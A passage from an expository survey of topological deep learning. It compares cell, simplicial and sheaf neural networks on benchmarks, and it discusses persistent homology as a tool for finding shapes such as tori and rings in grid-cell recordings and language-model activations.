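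The gains in ordinary chemistry were much smaller. On a 12,000-molecule version of ZINC, the cellular network roughly halved the error of the plain graph network GIN, from 0.163 to 0.079. SMCN, whose marking trick came from graph networks, reached 0.060. But Subgraphormer, a graph transformer that uses the same trick on the plain graph with a positional encoding, reached 0.063, and the difference is within the variation between runs.

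We don't yet know whether SMCN can fully capture orientability and homology. Its running time grows faster than the number of cells. Schmidt and colleagues found it too slow for their triangulations, so the refinement test doesn't include it.

### The 2026 challenge

The best evidence on how the two families compare overall comes from a contest. Bernárdez, Telyatnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Deep Learning Challenge 2026*, asked participants to implement published networks and run them on the same synthetic graphs. They analysed 65 of the 68 valid submissions, of which 34 were graph networks (including several sheaf networks) and 31 were topological. The graphs came from 12 settings that differed in the number of edges per node, how unevenly those edges were spread, and how often linked nodes belonged to the same community. Each entry was to run three times per setting.

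The first task was to identify each node's community. Topological entries averaged 43.4% accuracy and graph entries 42.4%. The best entry was a graph transformer, GRIT, at 52.1%, while the best topological entry reached 48.7%. Graph entries were very slightly ahead where linked nodes mostly belonged to different communities.

The second task was counting triangles, where the theory predicts a difference. The score was the squared error divided by the number of triangles in the test graphs, so lower is better.

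| Entries | Number | Mean triangle-counting error |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicial | 10 | 0.26 |
| Cell | 6 | 0.31 |
| Combinatorial | 8 | 0.36 |
| Hypergraph | 7 | 0.65 |
| All topological | 31 | 0.38 |
| All graph | 34 | 0.71 |

The graph networks' average error was 1.85 times that of the topological networks. The best entry, with an error of 0.0024, was a combinatorial network, a type that allows cells of several ranks without requiring them to fit together as a simplicial or cell complex does. But five graph entries that use subgraph counts, random walks or similar structural information were also in the top ten, with errors between 0.045 and 0.080. Their average was 0.06, against 0.82 for the other 29 graph entries. The hypergraph networks, whose sets of nodes need not be triangles, did almost as badly as the average graph network.

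Scores therefore depended much more on whether a network received information about triangles than on whether it was topological or graph-based. The organisers singled out those five entries after seeing the results, which exaggerates the contrast somewhat, but a gap of more than tenfold is large enough to allow for that. Counting triangles is also an odd test for a simplicial network, since the lifting has already listed them all. It tests whether the network's layers preserve the count. Some networks still lost it. The submitted version of SMCN scored 0.82, worse than the graph average, although a variant with a learned lifting scored 0.12.

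Bernárdez and colleagues acknowledge several limits to the comparison. The scores reflect the submitted entries rather than the best each design can do, since participants differed in how well they knew the original papers and didn't tune their entries equally. When an entry had several variants, the organisers kept the one with the best test accuracy on communities, which favours entries with more variants. Both tasks used one family of synthetic graphs, so performance on real data may differ. Because the entries differed in many ways at once, the averages can't isolate the effect of higher-order structure.

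The organisers suggest controlled ablations as the next step. In a simple one, a graph network would get the number of triangles at each node, and a simplicial network of the same size would get the triangles themselves. Both would be tuned equally on a task where the answer isn't a triangle count. If the simplicial network still did better, the advantage would come from the messages between triangles.

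## Do learned sheaves improve graph neural networks?

A sheaf neural network changes how it compares the features of linked nodes, without adding higher-dimensional cells to the graph as simplicial and cell networks do. An ordinary graph network blends each node's features with those of its neighbours, which works well when linked nodes tend to share a label. Under heterophily, linked nodes tend to have different labels, and blending can blur the differences needed to classify them. Extra layers can make this worse through oversmoothing, in which repeated averaging pulls all the nodes of a connected graph towards the same features. A sheaf network applies a linear map to each node's features before comparing them, in the hope that the right maps will prevent both problems.

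### Disagreement on an edge

A cellular sheaf on a graph consists of a vector space for each node, a vector space for each edge, and a linear map from each node's space to the space of every edge that touches it. The spaces are called stalks and the maps are called restriction maps. An edge e between nodes u and v has two restriction maps, which carry the features x_u and x_v into the edge's space. The disagreement on the edge is the difference between the two results, and the energy of the graph adds up the squared disagreements:

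$$E(x) = \sum_{e=uv} \lVert F_{u,e}\,x_u - F_{v,e}\,x_v \rVert^2$$

The sheaf Laplacian L collects the disagreements on a node's edges and uses the transposed maps to carry them back into the node's own space:

$$(Lx)_u = \sum_{e=uv} F_{u,e}^{\top}\left(F_{u,e}\,x_u - F_{v,e}\,x_v\right)$$

Sheaf diffusion changes the features at the rate −Lx, which lowers the energy toward its minimum. If every map is the identity, L is the ordinary graph Laplacian and diffusion averages features across neighbours.

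For two linked nodes with one number each, the sign of a single map determines whether they end up with opposite values or the same one. Suppose u has the map +1 and v has the map −1. The disagreement is x_u + x_v and the energy is (x_u + x_v)². Both numbers change at the same rate, −(x_u + x_v), so their difference stays fixed while their sum shrinks to zero. Starting from 3 and 1, they end at 1 and −1. If both maps were +1, the energy would be (x_u − x_v)² and both numbers would end at 2.

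Bodnar, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Sheaf Diffusion*, built a network that learns the maps from data. Each node has a table of d × f numbers, where d is the dimension of the stalk and f is the number of channels. One layer computes

$$X_{t+1} = X_t - \sigma\left(\Delta_{\mathcal{F}(t)}\,(I \otimes W_1)\,X_t\,W_2\right)$$

Here Δ is a rescaled sheaf Laplacian, W₁ mixes the d stalk dimensions, W₂ mixes the f channels and σ is a nonlinear function. In each layer, a small learned function predicts the two maps of every edge from the current features of its endpoints. The layer then mixes the features, computes the disagreements, carries them back to the nodes and subtracts the result from X_t. The maps can be diagonal matrices, which scale each stalk dimension separately; orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect; or unrestricted matrices.

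### What the separation theorem assumes

Bodnar and colleagues proved that, for any connected graph with two classes, there is a sheaf with one-dimensional stalks for which diffusion starting from almost any features separates the classes. The proof extends the two-node example by making all the maps negative at nodes in one class and positive at nodes in the other, so the two classes end up with opposite signs. Starting from 2 and 2 in the two-node example is an exception, because diffusion would take both numbers to zero.

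Ordinary graph diffusion uses equal maps at the two ends of an edge. Such maps can't separate two equally large classes if every edge joins one class to the other. One-dimensional stalks can't separate three or more classes. Diagonal maps are enough when the stalk dimension d is at least the number of classes, and orthogonal maps with d = 2 or d = 4 can separate up to 2d classes.

All these results describe diffusion that runs for an infinite time. Bodnar and colleagues argue that they matter for finite networks too, because diffusion converges exponentially fast. They acknowledge that ordinary graph networks with few layers can do well on heterophilic graphs, but say this doesn't contradict the theorem.

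The proof also sets the signs of the maps according to the labels, which the network is supposed to predict. So the theorem guarantees that good maps exist, but not that training will find them. Training did find them in a small synthetic test with two classes, where every edge joined nodes from different classes. The network learned opposite signs for the two ends of every edge.

On real data, the new networks came first on five of six strongly heterophilic graphs. The table below gives accuracies for five of the six. GGCN is an earlier graph network designed for heterophily, and the last row comes from a later study that fixed all the maps to the identity.

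| Network | Texas | Wisconsin | Cornell | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, a plain graph network | 55.1 | 51.8 | 60.5 | 53.4 | 64.8 |
| Network that ignores the links | 80.8 | 85.3 | 81.9 | 28.8 | 46.2 |
| GGCN | 84.9 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 55.2 | 71.1 |
| Best Neural Sheaf Diffusion | 86.0 | 89.4 | 86.5 | 56.3 | 68.7 |
| Identity maps | 88.0 | 88.8 | 86.0 | 53.3 | 67.4 |

On the first three graphs, the sheaf network beats the plain graph network by a wide margin, but a network that ignores the links achieves most of the same gain. These graphs are also tiny. Texas has 183 nodes, with about 37 in each test set, so one node changes accuracy by 2.7 points, which is more than the sheaf network's 1.1-point lead over GGCN there.

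### Fixing every map to the identity

The last row is from *On the Necessity of Learnable Sheaf Laplacians* (Hernandez Caralt, Gonzalez i Catala and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares published results for eight kinds of sheaf network with an Identity Sheaf Network, which keeps the rest of the architecture but learns no maps. There were 36 comparisons across the five graphs. The published network was ahead by more than one standard deviation in one, the original Neural Sheaf Diffusion on Squirrel, and behind by more than that in five. In the other 30, the difference was no more than one standard deviation.

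*Sheaf Neural Networks with Connection Laplacians* (Barbero, Bodnar and colleagues, 2022) presents one of the eight designs, which computes orthogonal maps from the geometry of the data before training. The concern was that learned maps might overfit and would take too much computation. The design matched the identity network on the three smallest graphs but was eight points worse on Squirrel.

On Texas, the identity network scores 33 points higher than the plain graph network, although neither learns any maps. Most of the original gap must therefore come from something other than learned maps. A likely cause is the residual connection, the "X_t −" at the start of the layer equation, which lets a node keep its own features instead of replacing them with an average.

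The comparison has weaknesses. The sheaf results come from separate papers with different tuning, and a modest gain could go undetected on the smallest graphs, where standard deviations are four or five points. On Squirrel and Chameleon, the identity network used a setting that overrides one entry in each product of maps, so it wasn't strictly an identity sheaf.

Hernandez Caralt and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing good heterophily from bad. In a school network where every edge joins a teacher to a pupil, neighbours always have different labels. But one round of averaging gives each teacher the features of pupils and vice versa, so a classifier only has to learn the swap. Averaging fails when the classes have similar neighbourhoods. The study measured how much neighbourhoods differ between each pair of classes and counted a graph as good if every pair scored above 0.2. Each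 graph's lowest score was between 0.54 and 0.98, so all five passed, but none would have passed the original theory's threshold of 1.

The team also tested whether trained networks behave like diffusion, in which case disagreement should shrink towards zero from layer to layer under the learned maps but not under identity maps. To compare networks fairly, they measured disagreement as energy divided by the squared size of the features. Disagreement was generally higher under the learned maps than under the identity, the opposite of the prediction. The identity network also showed no more oversmoothing than the sheaf network. This isn't very surprising, because the identity networks had at most five layers, and a theorem about infinite depth may have little bearing on such shallow networks.

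Deep sheaf networks can still oversmooth. *Demystifying Oversmoothing in Sheaf Neural Networks* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that having many ways for neighbours to agree doesn't prevent this. An identity sheaf with ten-dimensional stalks has ten independent ways, but all of them give every node the same features. Across ten models, those that broke the paper's stricter criterion collapsed as layers were added, while those that met it stayed stable. This stability is useful only for tasks that benefit from a deep network.

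### Eight ways to choose the maps

The five small graphs were never a good test of whether learned maps help. *Joint Diffusion Processes as an Inductive Bias in Sheaf Neural Networks* (Hernandez Caralt, Bernárdez Gil et al., 2024) showed their limits and proposed a synthetic task instead. *Learned, Relied Upon, or Necessary?* (Liu, 2026) provides the best evidence so far, using five larger heterophilic graphs with 10,000 to 49,000 nodes.

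Liu trained eight versions of Deep Neural Sheaf Diffusion, a recent network related to the original. All had eight layers and eight-dimensional stalks, and they differed only in their maps, except that two versions also had extra layers, applied to each node separately, to bring their parameter count back up to that of the full version. Liu trained each version on ten train-test splits and chose its learning rate separately from four candidates, which required 1,600 training runs.

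The scores are accuracy for Roman-Empire and Amazon-Ratings, and AUROC for the other three graphs. AUROC is the probability that the network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

| Maps | Roman-Empire | Amazon-Ratings | Questions | Tolokers | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full: learned matrices for each edge | .845 | .478 | .772 | .846 | .935 |
| Identity | .774 | .431 | .730 | .841 | .945 |
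| Learned diagonal matrices for each edge | .816 | .461 | .752 | .840 | .938 |
| Identity, with extra layers | .795 | .422 | .739 | .839 | .945 |
| One learned pair per layer | .779 | .446 | .729 | .840 | .948 |
| One learned pair per layer, with extra layers | .805 | .435 | .741 | .842 | .946 |
| Full, shuffled once among edges | .719 | .454 | .776 | .844 | .905 |
| Full, reshuffled at every pass | .777 | .476 | .775 | .849 | .926 |

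Learned maps clearly help on Roman-Empire, a graph of the words in a Wikipedia article, with edges for word order and grammar. The task is to predict each word's grammatical role. Full maps beat diagonal maps by 2.9 points and identity maps by 7.0, and extra parameters elsewhere in the network didn't close the gap. Shuffling the maps among the edges removed the advantage, so the advantage depends on each edge having its own map. The learned maps also reflect the grammar, since the roles of two connected words explain about half of the variation in how the network transforms a message between them.

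On Minesweeper, whose graph is a grid, a model with one pair of maps per layer scored 0.0135 higher than the full version, with 1,024 map parameters instead of 132,096. This makes sense because every adjacent square counts equally in the game.

On both Amazon-Ratings and Questions, the full version beat the identity by more than four points, but randomly reshuffling the maps at every pass did just as well, to within 0.003. So the network benefited from having many different maps, and matching them to particular edges added almost nothing. On Tolokers, the full version's lead over the identity was only 0.006 and could be due to chance.

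Even the Roman-Empire result may not carry over to other sheaf networks. In the original Neural Sheaf Diffusion, the full maps scored 69.5%, compared with 80.4% for the identity with extra layers, and scored lower on all ten splits. Liu used a single learning rate for that comparison, and one of the full runs collapsed, so better tuning might reduce the gap. Liu also compares sheaf networks only with one another. The study's best score on Roman-Empire, 84.5%, is about the same as that of the best plain graph network in TopoBench and nearly five points below that of the best simplicial or cell network, although the settings were different.

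### Why a network can rely on maps it didn't need

Liu also changed the maps in trained networks, keeping all other weights frozen. The table shows how much the score dropped, next to the full version's lead over an identity network trained from scratch.

| Data set | Drop after switching to identity maps | Drop after shuffling maps among edges | Lead over identity after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
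| Roman-Empire | .323 | .260 | +.070 |
| Amazon-Ratings | .237 | .126 | +.047 |
| Questions | .122 | .025 | +.042 |
| Tolokers | .194 | .094 | +.006 |
| Minesweeper | .371 | .110 | −.010 |

Both changes lowered the score of all 50 trained networks. Switching to identity maps lowered scores most on Minesweeper, the only graph where a network trained with identity maps did better than the full version.

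A trained network can rely on a particular map because its other weights have adapted to it. Suppose a network multiplies a message x by a map of −1 and then by an output weight of −1, so its score is x. Changing the map to +1 after training turns the score into −x and reverses every answer. But if the map had been +1 from the start, the network would have learned an output weight of +1 and given the same answers.

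Different maps for different neighbours are harder to replace, because a single set of output weights has to handle all the messages. Liu analyses a model in which each neighbour carries the same yes-or-no signal plus noise, but along its own direction. Learned maps can rotate the signals into line before the network averages them. Without the maps, the average signal is a shorter vector m. If c is the ratio of signal to noise after alignment and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the accuracies are

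$$\Phi(c) \text{ with maps}, \qquad \Phi(c\,m_1) \text{ with the maps removed}, \qquad \Phi(c\,\lVert m \rVert) \text{ after refitting}$$

where m₁ is the part of m along the direction that the original output weights read. Take two neighbours whose signals are at right angles, with c = 2. The average signal has length 0.71, of which 0.5 lies along the original direction. Accuracy is 97.7% with the maps, falls to 84.1% when they are removed, and recovers to 92.1% when the output weights are refitted. If the two signals point in opposite directions, they cancel and no output weights can do better than chance. The maps are then necessary.

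Liu confirmed both extremes by training small networks with eight neighbours. When all the signals already pointed the same way, removing the learned maps cut accuracy from 99.8% to 77.3%, although a network trained without maps reached 99.9%. When the signals were spread evenly round a circle, the network with learned maps still scored 99.8%, compared with 49.1% for the one without them.

The frozen tests were also a poor guide to which tasks needed separate maps. On Questions, replacing every map with the layer's average lowered the score by only 0.019, but training with one shared pair of maps per layer lowered it by 0.043. On Minesweeper, the shuffle alone lowered the score by 0.110, while training with a shared pair improved it.

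The same caution applies to *A Bochner–Weitzenböck Decomposition for Cellular Sheaf Laplacians, Curvature and Neural Sheaf Diffusion* (Guadagnuolo, Borgi and colleagues, 2026). The paper splits the sheaf Laplacian into a part that spreads features and a local remainder, and uses the first part to give each node a "conviction" score. Removing the highest-scoring nodes from a frozen network did the most damage, regardless of how many nodes were removed. The score is therefore useful for finding the nodes that a trained network relies on, but not for judging whether learning the maps was worthwhile. The paper also reports that general maps, when normalised, drift during training towards the behaviour of the ordinary graph Laplacian. That might help explain why identity maps do so well, although the same learned maps stay far from the identity when measured without normalisation.

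### Twists around a triangle

One property of a sheaf, its holonomy, does depend on cycles. Holonomy is the combined transformation a vector undergoes as it travels around a cycle. If the three edges of a triangle rotate a two-dimensional vector by 10°, 20° and 60° as it passes from node to node, it returns to its starting node turned by 90°. A sheaf is flat if vectors return unchanged from every cycle.

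Holonomy, the twist a vector picks up when carried around a loop, could in principle help a network count triangles, which ordinary message passing can't generally do. After three rounds of message passing on a triangle in a simplified network, each node receives its own vector back from both directions, and the two copies add up to the original vector times 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle of twist. This factor is 2 for a triangle with no twist and 0 for a twist of 90°. The drawback is that if a loop turns vectors by anything other than a whole number of full turns, the only features that agree on all its edges are zero.

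In *Do Sheaf Neural Networks Use Holonomy?* (2026), Grover and Bourgerie trained three-layer sheaf networks to count triangles in synthetic graphs. The average twist rose from about 1° with 30 training graphs to 45° with 3,000. They then froze the networks and replaced the learned rotations with a flat version, a shuffled version or the identity. For networks trained on 1,000 graphs, these replacements raised the mean squared error by 1.5 to 2.0. This made the networks worse than always predicting the average, which gives an error of about 1 on the scaled target.

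But the networks didn't need the twist. Networks trained with identity maps could do better than those with learned rotations, and with 3,000 graphs their error was 0.18. A simple regression on the numbers of links per node had an error of 0.05 after training on only 30 graphs. Networks with more twist didn't count better, and the amount of twist didn't predict how much worse a network performed when flattened. On random graphs where every node had six links, networks developed twist without learning to count at all.

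Flattening the rotations also changes each edge's map and everything in the later layers, so even the damage to frozen networks can't be attributed to the loops. Grover and Bourgerie studied only two-dimensional rotations, triangles and synthetic graphs. Their results leave open whether some other task needs holonomy, but they give no reason to think that the network uses a learned twist to count.

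### Performance on new graphs

The real-data tests above used one graph at a time, with some nodes labelled and others held out. Most applications in chemistry and biology need a network that works on graphs that were not in its training data. Fiorini, Coppola and Liò (2026), in *Benchmarking Sheaf Neural Networks for Inductive Tasks*, tested sheaf networks in this setting on 14 data sets. They first ran 1,890 short experiments that varied the type of map, the stalk dimension, the way messages spread and six standard components of graph networks, such as residual connections, dropout and edge features.

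The standard components accounted for 26.7% of the variation in scores, and all the sheaf choices together accounted for 21.1%. Removing residual connections made results worse on all 14 data sets, while removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, improved them on all 14. As long as the standard components were tuned, a single sheaf design with general maps and four-dimensional stalks did nearly as well on every data set as a design chosen for that data set.

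Among the sheaf choices, the type of map mattered most. General maps beat orthogonal ones on 13 of the 14 data sets, whereas orthogonal maps had done best overall in Bodnar and colleagues' node-classification tests. Fiorini and colleagues suggest that orthogonal maps do worse because they preserve vector length and so can't weaken a neighbour's message. Larger stalks helped on 13 data sets, but the improvement was no greater on large graphs or on tasks that require information to travel far. Larger stalks seem to add capacity rather than fix a specific weakness of graph networks.

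These percentages depend on the range of settings in the experiment, and removing every residual connection is a drastic change. None of the runs used identity maps, so the benchmark compares types of learned map but doesn't measure how much learning them helps.

The team then trained the best designs in full and compared them with published results for other networks. Sheaf networks didn't match the best competitor on any data set. They were behind by an average of 1.4% on the four data sets where they came closest and 30% on the four where they did worst. On ZINC, the set of molecules from the earlier tests of cell networks, their lowest error was 0.088, compared with 0.065 for the graph network GIN with the same kinds of standard component. In predicting the functions of peptides, the best sheaf network scored 0.638, compared with 0.726 for the plain network GCN, also with those components.

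Better software may make such comparisons easier. The usual implementation builds a matrix with d rows for every node, which takes a lot of memory. *Sheaf-MPNN* (Borgi, Severino and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that computes the same operations edge by edge and covers 15 families of sheaf network, with shared settings for experiments. A shared library removes one source of unfairness, but a test still needs identity maps and well-tuned graph networks as baselines.

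### Disagreement among agents

Sheaves can also describe people or software agents without any neural network. In Hansen and Ghrist's *Opinion Dynamics on Discourse Sheaves* (2020), each node's stalk contains a person's private opinions and each edge's stalk contains the topics that two people discuss. The restriction maps describe how each person expresses their opinions to the other. As *Selective Adaptation of Beliefs and Communication on Cellular Sheaves* (2026) notes, a person can have a different map for each neighbour and so reveal different things to each.

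In the basic model, called sheaf diffusion, everyone adjusts their opinions to reduce disagreement with their neighbours. According to *Topological Community Detection* (2023), Hansen and Ghrist proved that this process converges exponentially fast to agreement on every edge. A more realistic version weakens a neighbour's influence when the two opinions are too far apart.

Agreement on every edge means only that people's expressed opinions match. If two colleagues discuss taxes but never transport, the energy can be zero while they disagree completely about transport. Sometimes agreement on every edge is possible only if every opinion is zero. Suppose three friends each have one opinion, and all of them speak honestly except that one tells another the opposite of what they think. Agreement in all three conversations would require x₁ = x₂, x₂ = x₃ and x₃ = −x₁, so all three opinions must be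 zero. This is the same obstruction as a twist around a triangle.

The convergence theorem applies to the model and doesn't show that real people or agents behave this way. Using the energy to measure real disagreement also requires knowing the maps. An analyst who fits them only to make neighbours agree can remove all measured disagreement by setting every map to zero. The maps have to come from outside knowledge, such as a record of which topics each pair discusses, or from a fitting method that rules out trivial solutions like this one. A matched baseline would be the plain distance between the agents' statements, which is the energy with identity maps. The sheaf would be worth its extra complexity if its energy predicted failures of coordination better than that distance did.

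In *Applied Sheaf Theory For Multi-agent Artificial Intelligence (Reinforcement Learning) Systems*, Schmid (2025) proposes coordinating AI agents with sheaves, using sheaf diffusion to bring them to agreement without a central controller. The paper is a 42-month research plan rather than a tested method, with application and evaluation scheduled for the last six months.

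## Can persistent homology show how a network represents a concept?

Some concepts have a natural shape. The days of the week form a cycle, while positions along a line of text run from one end to the other. If a neural network arranges its activations in the same shape, persistent homology might detect it. Neuroscientists have tried this on brain recordings, where they had a clear prediction to test.

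### The torus in grid cells

Grid cells are neurons that fire whenever an animal stands at one of many locations, which form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. Cells in the same group, called a module, have patterns with the same spacing and orientation, but shifted relative to one another. If the animal walks one full period of the pattern in either of two directions, the whole module returns to the same activity. The module's possible activity states therefore form a torus, the shape made by gluing together the opposite sides of a rhombus. Continuous attractor models predict that connections among the cells keep their activity on this torus even when the animal isn't moving through space.

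Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, tested the prediction in three rats, which foraged in a square box, ran on a wheel-shaped track and slept. They identified six modules and analysed 65 to 149 cells in each during foraging in the box. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Smooth each cell's firing over time and sample all the firing rates every 50 milliseconds, leaving out moments when a waking rat was nearly still.
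2. Keep the 15,000 samples with the most activity.
3. Reduce them to six principal components, the six directions in which the samples vary most.
4. Keep 1,200 points from the densest neighbourhoods.
5. Compute a barcode, using a distance based on how strongly points belong to each other's neighbourhoods.

A torus should give four long bars, one for its single component, two for its loops and one for its void. All six modules showed these bars in the recordings from the box. As a control, Gardner and colleagues shifted each cell's firing by a different random amount of time and repeated the analysis, doing this 1,000 times. The four bars were longer than any from the shifted data. They describe this test as a heuristic because the statistics of barcodes aren't well established. Shifting the cells separately also destroys every relationship between them, so the test rules out independent cells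 as the explanation but not every other kind of coordinated activity.

Other shapes have the same four bars, such as a sphere with two separate circles attached. A Klein bottle also has them when homology is computed with the coefficients of 0 and 1 used earlier. Gardner and colleagues avoided that confusion by working modulo 47, which gives a Klein bottle only one loop and no void. According to *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, homology is enough to identify a surface when the shape is locally two-dimensional and orientable, with no edges or singular points. Gardner and colleagues took a more direct approach, using the two loops to assign two angles to every moment of the recording, which gave it a position on a torus. The vast majority of cells fired around a single position.

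Cells with regular hexagonal patterns and a common spacing produce a torus automatically, so the track and sleep tests are more informative than the result in the box. On the track, the hexagonal patterns were distorted but the torus remained. During sleep, when the rats had no changing location to follow, the torus appeared in five of the six modules in REM sleep and four in slow-wave sleep. In those modules, cells stayed near their waking positions on the torus, shifting by about 30 degrees on average, compared with 136 degrees when the team shuffled the cells. A fifth module showed a torus in slow-wave sleep when the team analysed only the cells that fire in bursts. The module with no torus in either kind of sleep had only 72 cells, which may have been too few.

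*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports the same torus in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads held still. This is good supporting evidence, since one-dimensional running can't by itself produce a two-dimensional surface. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found that neural oscillations play a key part in making the torus appear, so the cells' spatial patterns may not fully explain it.

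In this work, homology confirmed a shape that theory had predicted. It suited the task because nobody can look directly at a cloud of points in six dimensions. A three-dimensional picture made with UMAP, a method for compressing data, also looked like a torus, but the barcodes let the team measure the shape and compare it with controls. The rat study didn't alter the cells' activity, however, so it can't show that a rat uses the torus to find its way.

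### Seven days on a circle

The days of the week are a simpler case. Suppose an experimenter averages a language model's activations for each day over many sentences, and the seven averages are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1. Two days that are k steps apart are then separated by a distance of

$$d_k = 2\sin\left(\frac{\pi k}{7}\right), \qquad d_1 = 0.868, \quad d_2 = 1.564, \quad d_3 = 1.950$$

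At scale 0.868, each day joins its two neighbours, which closes a ring. At 1.564, each day also joins the days two steps away. The resulting triangles each cover only three consecutive days, so the centre stays open. At 1.950, every day joins every other and the ring fills in. The H1 barcode therefore has a single bar from 0.868 to 1.950.

By the stability theorem, some of this bar must survive as long as no point moves by more than 0.27. Averages over many sentences might meet this condition, but single activations vary much more. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found a typical scatter of 0.65 times the ring's radius around each day's average in ordinary web text. Most of this scatter came from the preceding words, which shift all seven days together. The scatter fell to 0.23 after making seven copies of each excerpt that differed only in the day and subtracting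 the average of the seven.

With only seven points, a single misplaced day can also make the bar much shorter. If Wednesday lies far from the circle, the ring can't close until Tuesday joins Thursday at 1.564, so the bar shrinks from 1.08 to 0.39. A short bar would be weak evidence anyway, since four points are enough to make a loop.

The barcode also doesn't depend on which day is which. Swapping the labels for Monday and Thursday would leave it unchanged. Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 ways, counting rotations and reflections as the same, and only one is the calendar order. Gupta and colleagues checked that the shortest closed route through the seven averages visits the days in that order. If the labels were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 360. The route is therefore better evidence for a weekly cycle than the loop bar is, and finding it doesn't require homology.

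A plot of two principal components would show this circle equally well, because seven points on a flat circle lie in a plane and the plot keeps all the distances between them. It can also label the days. Homology is more useful when a flat plot could mislead. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier work by Adam Yedidia, who found that the vectors GPT-2 uses for word position form a helix. Seen from its end, a helix looks like a circle, although it never closes. A barcode computed in the full space could show the difference if the turns of the helix are far enough apart.

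### Circles and curves in language models

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, not persistent homology, to find circles in GPT-2's activations for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped similar directions into clusters, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time and plotted the principal components. They also ranked 1,000 clusters by how poorly each one splits into simpler features, and the clusters for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th.

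To find out whether models use the circles, the team asked them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The team then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of that activation with its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a question about the other day, so the circle carries enough information to set the starting day. GPT-2 also has a circle of days, but it answered only 8 of the 49 correctly, about the same as guessing.

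Networks trained only on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, also form circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes this as a regular finding across many studies. With P numbers on the clock, the vector for number i is approximately

$$e_i \approx r\left(\cos\frac{2\pi i}{P},\; \sin\frac{2\pi i}{P}\right)$$

Researchers can find these circles by splitting the network's weights and activations into waves of different frequencies. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues causally tested their account of the computation by removing chosen frequencies from a trained network. Neither finding the circles this way nor running the test requires a barcode.

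*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) compares such networks and finds that the shape in the first layer depends on how the network combines its two inputs. If the network keeps the two vectors side by side, each pair of numbers has a position on two circles, and together these positions form a torus. If it adds the vectors, the result is a disc, because the sum of two vectors of length 1 can have any length from 0 to 2. This small difference in design can therefore produce very different barcodes, since a disc has no loops or voids. But the disc is a linear projection of the torus, and both kinds of network end up with the same circular arrangement of answers.

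Conversely, a shape with no holes can matter a great deal. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters are already on the line. They first found ten dictionary features that respond to different ranges of this count. They then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six principal components captured 95% of the variation. In those six dimensions, the averages form a long, twisting curve.

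The curve has two ends, so it has the same homology as a straight line or a single point. A barcode might even mislead, because two parts of a twisting curve that pass close together can produce a loop bar. The way the curve bends matters here because it keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without very large activations. It also lets attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between words, rotate the curve. Some heads align the current count with the line width at a small offset, so they respond strongly when the line is nearly full.

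Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the model. Removing the six-dimensional space harmed predictions mostly when the next token was a line break. Replacing one count's average activation with another's changed whether the model broke the line. They did not use persistent homology to find or test the curve.

### The same loop with different computations

A barcode can't show whether a network uses a ring, because that depends on the network's later weights. Suppose two networks have the same ring of days at layer 5, but only one of them uses it. In the other, every later weight that acts on the plane of the ring is zero. The barcodes at layer 5 are still identical.

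Even when a model uses a ring, the ring doesn't show how the model calculates. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds six and eight in base ten to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It doesn't rotate August by half a turn, although its months lie on a circle. The features that compute the sum have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, not 12. This is consistent with the interventions by Engels and colleagues if the model reads the starting month from the circle and then does the sum elsewhere.

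Gupta and colleagues also questioned whether the ring of days is continuous. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very early" shift a day towards the previous one, as if the ring recorded time within the week. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts, but clock times moved a day by at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather caused similarly small shifts. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it the same distance in a direction off the ring changed the hour by one to two hours.

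When the team moved activations steadily around the ring in an early layer, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. The names of the days explain a substantial part of this stepwise pattern, but not all of it. Days are also an unusually discrete concept, so the result may not apply to a concept like colour.

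The barcode of the seven averages would be the same for a continuous ring and for seven separate states, because averaging removes whatever lies between the days. A barcode of the individual activations could distinguish them. The loop would appear at a scale near zero if the ring were densely filled, but only at a scale large enough to connect neighboring clusters if the activations formed seven tight clusters. This still wouldn't show whether the model uses the points between the days.

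### Do layers simplify the shape of the data?

A more ambitious use of homology is to follow a whole class of inputs through a network. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim argued in *Topology of deep neural networks* (2020) that networks classify data by simplifying its topology. Their artificial data sets included nine pairs of interlocking rings, with one ring of each pair in each class. They trained networks to almost perfect accuracy and counted components, loops and voids after every layer. They measured the distance between two points as the number of steps between them in a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours. They chose the scale that gave the correct counts for the input and used it for every layer.

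In nearly every case, each class ended as one component with no holes. The numbers of components and holes fell faster in networks that used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, than in those that used the smooth function tanh. The final result is expected, because a network trained to output nearly 0 for one class and nearly 1 for the other has to squeeze each class into a tight cluster. The claims about how quickly the simplification happens, and in which layers, are more interesting.

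For real data, the answer depends heavily on the scale. The table gives the total number of components, loops and voids for handwritten zeros from MNIST.

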